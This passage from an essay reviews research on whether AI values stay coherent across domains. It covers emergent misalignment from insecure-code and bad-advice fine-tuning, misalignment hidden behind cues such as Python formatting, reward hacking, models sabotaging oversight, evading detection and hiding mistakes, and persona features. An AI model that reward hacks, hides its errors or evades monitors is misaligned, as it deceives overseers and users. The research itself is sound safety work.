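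METR's results are strong evidence that absolute coherence within a task has increased. The evidence on relative coherence is much weaker. The 2023 survey suggests a decline, but its question was vague. Error-incoherence compares a model's variable errors with its other errors, not with what the model could achieve by coordinating itself better. Neither the survey nor error-incoherence measures whether the model's values agree across domains.

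### Accidents or a wrong goal

Sohl-Dickstein concluded from his survey that people should worry less about an AI system threatening human survival by relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal. If capable systems remain incoherent, he expects the dangers to look more like industrial accidents or misinformation. He also thinks developers would notice incoherence at every stage, whereas a coherent system with a wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests.

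Hägele and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. As models improve, they may make fewer random errors and learn the training objective better, so most of the remaining errors would come from the objective itself. The researchers therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks like this kind of failure, although METR's findings don't show how consistently the model would cheat if it repeated the same task.

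Their critics think that how dangerous a system is depends more on its capability than on its coherence. The commenter who distinguished the two kinds of coherence accepts that the first superintelligent system may be very incoherent in the relative sense, but still expects it to be disastrous. The commenter compares people with an ant colony. People have many unrelated projects and often get in their own way, but if they want to build on the site of an anthill, the ants' preferences make little difference. On this view, a system can be dangerous without a single overriding goal, as long as it has preferences about how the world should be and enough power to act on them.

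The growth in time horizons supports the critics on one point, since a system that can follow a plan for many hours could also follow a harmful one. But it doesn't show that any current system has a harmful plan. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that intelligence and coherence starting to rise together would be a warning sign, but developers may find this hard to recognise. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, and warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection.

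## Do values trained in one domain carry over to others?

A model that has learned to cheat on software tests might still behave well in every other domain. If so, training can easily leave a system with values that conflict between domains. But learning to cheat might also change how the model behaves in general. If changing a model's values in one domain shifts them in the same direction elsewhere, the system stays more coherent, though perhaps with values nobody wanted.

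### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026. They fine-tuned several language models, which means they trained finished models a little further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with Python programming, and the assistant replied with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention.

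Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks. The misalignment therefore spread to other domains but was strongest on questions that resembled the training tasks.

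Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, users asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the ordinary questions. The second control is more informative because those models learned to write the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant can write flawed code on request without malice, whereas secretly adding flaws to a stranger's program is hard to explain innocently.

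The effect varies considerably between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code has this effect only on the versions specialised for programming.

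Training a model on wrong answers in one domain can make it behave badly in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while none of the matching sets of correct answers did. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

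Some of these questions may be closer to the training data than they seem. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses* points out that a model trained on risky financial advice will probably give a bad answer to a question about making a quick buck, which is still a financial question. Its stricter test counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if a second model judges the answer to be outside the training domain. If a model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank, that answer would presumably count.

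### How far the change spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the spread follows a pattern. They used six open models, including the newer Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, and 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on each question and measured how far it was from the model's average activity on the training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100.

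Questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness fell with every increase in distance. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. The correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so they are less informative about any single question. The harmfulness ratings are also rough, since GPT-5.4's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.60.

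The format of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers to the usual test questions fell by about half on average. So the effects of training may not follow the domains that seem natural to a person, such as medicine. The model may group a question about blood donation with other requests for advice, but the same question inside a Python function with programming.

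### Why the broad change comes first

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning causes broad misalignment by wearing away a model's earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice also broadly misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. That model already gave some bad answers before fine-tuning, mostly in a few narrow areas, but the erosion of safety training can't fully explain why its misalignment became broad.

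Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for another explanation by forcing a model to learn only the narrow behaviour. Their 2026 paper has the title *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report that they did this with a penalty on drifting from the original model. In general form, training then minimises

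error on the examples + λ × (difference from the original model's predictions),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, because it needed a smaller change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was also more stable, since the narrowly misaligned model became broadly misaligned after a little more training without the penalty.

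A toy calculation shows why a broad change can be cheaper. Suppose a model has one setting, s, that makes its advice more harmful in every domain, and another, m, that affects only medicine. Both start at 0, and the training examples require

s + m = 1.

If we measure the size of a change by s² + m², the smallest one that fits is s = m = ½, with a size of ½. A purely medical change, with s = 0 and m = 1, has a size of 1. The smaller change makes advice in every other domain half as harmful as the medical advice, although no example required that. Medical advice is still the most harmful, as in the experiments with coding prompts.

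An agent whose values differ in a single domain is therefore possible, but training on that domain alone is unlikely to produce it first. The training also has to penalize the spread of those values to other domains. In the toy model, a few examples of good legal and financial advice would do this, because they would require s to be 0, so m would have to account for the whole change.

### Keeping the change in one domain

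Kaczér and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned it on harmful examples from one domain and added 5% more examples, all harmless conversations that misaligned models predict much worse than aligned models do. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training domain | Other questions, no additions | Own domain, no additions | Other questions, with additions | Own domain, with additions |
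|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 51.6% | 0.3% | 52.8% |
| Law | 25.3% | 22.7% | 0.8% | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 51.7% | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 18.2% |

The additions removed about 94% of the misalignment on other questions and left the harmful behaviour in the training domain almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern was the same in all four domains. A penalty on drift was less selective. In medicine, it cut misalignment on other questions to 1.6% but also reduced harmful medical answers to 35.8%, probably because Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the harmful examples.

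Retraining a misaligned model in one domain can also largely correct its general behaviour without fully removing the original fault. Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Either 120 examples of secure code or 120 correct health answers removed almost all the broad misalignment. At the end of retraining, though, the model retrained only on health answers was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

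However, a fast repair can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also found that about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model Qwen2.5-14B, which then resisted further misalignment. But most of this effect disappeared when they made the safe answers the same length as the harmful ones.

### Misalignment behind a cue

Companies rarely train a model on one kind of example, so any harmful examples that get into a large training set will be mixed with harmless ones. These are roughly the conditions under which a fault stays in one domain.

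Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

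Even when only a tenth of the examples were ordinary conversations, the models behaved well in ordinary conversation. But the Python format brought back the full range of bad behaviour, including harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and that harmless data mainly corrects the general ones.

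In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA is a narrow measure of ability, but the result shows that a harmful tendency in one context needn't make a model worse elsewhere.

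The evidence about later harmless training is weaker. GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, after which it gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format. That was about ten times the rate without the format, but still low enough that a developer might reasonably regard the fault as nearly fixed.

The same method also revealed misalignment in one of the original controls, models trained on insecure code for teaching. The GPT-4.1 versions appeared aligned on plain questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. The GPT-4o versions did so only 0.3% of the time.

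### Well behaved in chat, badly behaved at work

The most realistic example comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). It studied models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. The models learned to reward hack, or cheat for high scores, and also became misaligned in other ways.

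Dubiński and colleagues then gave the misaligned models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. They report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. On some agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of just talking, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained. If a model had misbehaved in 20% of these tasks before safety training, it could still misbehave in 14% afterward.

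In this case, good examples from one domain didn't fully carry over to another, whereas a narrow set of insecure code examples changed the model's behaviour almost everywhere. The toy model allows for both outcomes. If the chat examples require good behaviour only in chat, training can satisfy them by changing a setting specific to chat, leaving agentic behaviour much as it was.

Reward hacking doesn't always spread so widely. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it showed 0% misalignment on their main test, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

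MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. This inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. The method resembles the control in which users asked for insecure code. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad intentions, so learning it is less likely to make the model misbehave elsewhere. The researchers also tried a variant that needed less compute, in which they added the permission to finished attempts and then fine-tuned a model on them. That model was still misaligned, especially in agentic tests.

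Inoculation, which adds an instruction permitting bad behavior during training, can turn that instruction into a cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction permitting this, then asked them unrelated questions with the same instruction in place. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when trained on answers written by another model, and 11.6% when trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may explain only part of this drop, because the rate also fell to 6.3% when the researchers trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed.

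The two sets of results are compatible, because these supervised experiments are much smaller than Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs and Anthropic tested its models without the training instruction. Inoculation may greatly reduce misalignment in normal use but leave some that could return when a prompt includes an instruction like the one used in training.

### Three readings

Suppose a model refuses to deceive anyone in chat but hides its mistakes when it works as a software agent. We could describe this behavior in at least three ways.

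An AI system may have two sets of values, caring about honesty in chat and about passing tests in software work, which would be between-domain incoherence.

An AI system may have one set of values with a learned condition, like a boxer who is happy to hit people in the ring and nowhere else. A single utility function can describe the boxer if the outcomes are defined in advance to include where the fight takes place.

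Or the system may have no stable values and imitate whatever usually follows text like its input. Dragonevskiy's predictor, for example, gave opposite answers in formal and casual styles.

All three models could get the same score on a test that only counts bad behaviour in each setting. We can tell the first two apart by letting the model make decisions in one setting that affect the other. Suppose it can pay a dollar to install or remove a monitor that stops it from hiding mistakes in software work. A model with two sets of values might pay to install the monitor while chatting, then pay to remove it while programming. It would end up with no monitor, as it began, but two dollars poorer. A model with one conditional set of values would want the same thing in both settings.

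| Test | Two sets of values | One set with a condition | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the monitor in both settings | Conflicting decisions | The same decision | Depends on the wording |
| Reword a task but keep its setting and results | Same choice | Same choice | Choice may change |
| Offer different amounts of honesty and test success | Steady exchange rate in each setting, but the rates differ | Steady rates that depend on the setting | No steady rate, unless the imitated character has one |

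Imitation is the hardest possibility to rule out. A model that was good at imitating a character with settled preferences would appear to have a set of values for as long as it kept imitating that character. It would therefore be useful to find out what makes the model switch to a different character.

Much of the evidence suggests that values carry over because models imitate a character. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that grew stronger in misaligned models. The most influential pattern responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a matching pattern for the helpful assistant.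 This pattern weakens in misaligned models, and restoring it reduced their misalignment score to below 1%.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models, where strengthening a single pattern produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these patterns found recurring stories about villains and domination.

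Misalignment can also appear without any training, when a prompt contains examples of harmful answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such prompts usually give a series of questions with harmful answers, then leave the last question unanswered. This format exposes the model to harmful text and also encourages it to continue in the same role.

Some cues that change a model's answers are too superficial for anyone's values to sensibly depend on them. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Most of the trained models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given both this instruction and a question with the same unusual formatting as the training examples, but they rarely or never did so without the instruction. However, an instruction never to adopt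 unexpected characters also produced the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness of the answers by 50 points or more out of 100.

Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that a switch to one evil character doesn't explain all this. When they fine-tuned four models on insecure code, harmfulness was strongly related to distance from that code in all four. When they instead told the models to be evil, there was no consistent relationship. The internal patterns also differed between datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, removing the pattern associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the pattern associated with the medical advice lowered it to 1.3%. The models seem to have learned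 different tendencies from different data, each strongest near the data it came from. This fits a learned condition at least as well as a single borrowed character.

After a short fine-tuning, a model's behavior is therefore most likely a mixture of imitation and learned rules about when to act a certain way. These models show little sign of having two settled sets of values. The Anthropic models are harder to classify because they learned to cheat by succeeding at tasks rather than by copying examples. An agent that adapts its methods to keep its score high behaves more as if it has a goal.

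All these experiments mainly count or score harmful answers, which can't show whether the answers fit a utility function. Researchers could find out by giving a conditionally misaligned model the graded comparisons that Ajayi and colleagues used to measure consistency by category, once in plain form and once in the Python format. If the model's choices were consistent within each format but differed between them, it would have something like two sets of values. If they were consistent only in plain form, the harmful behaviour would be better described as a disturbance than as a second set of goals.
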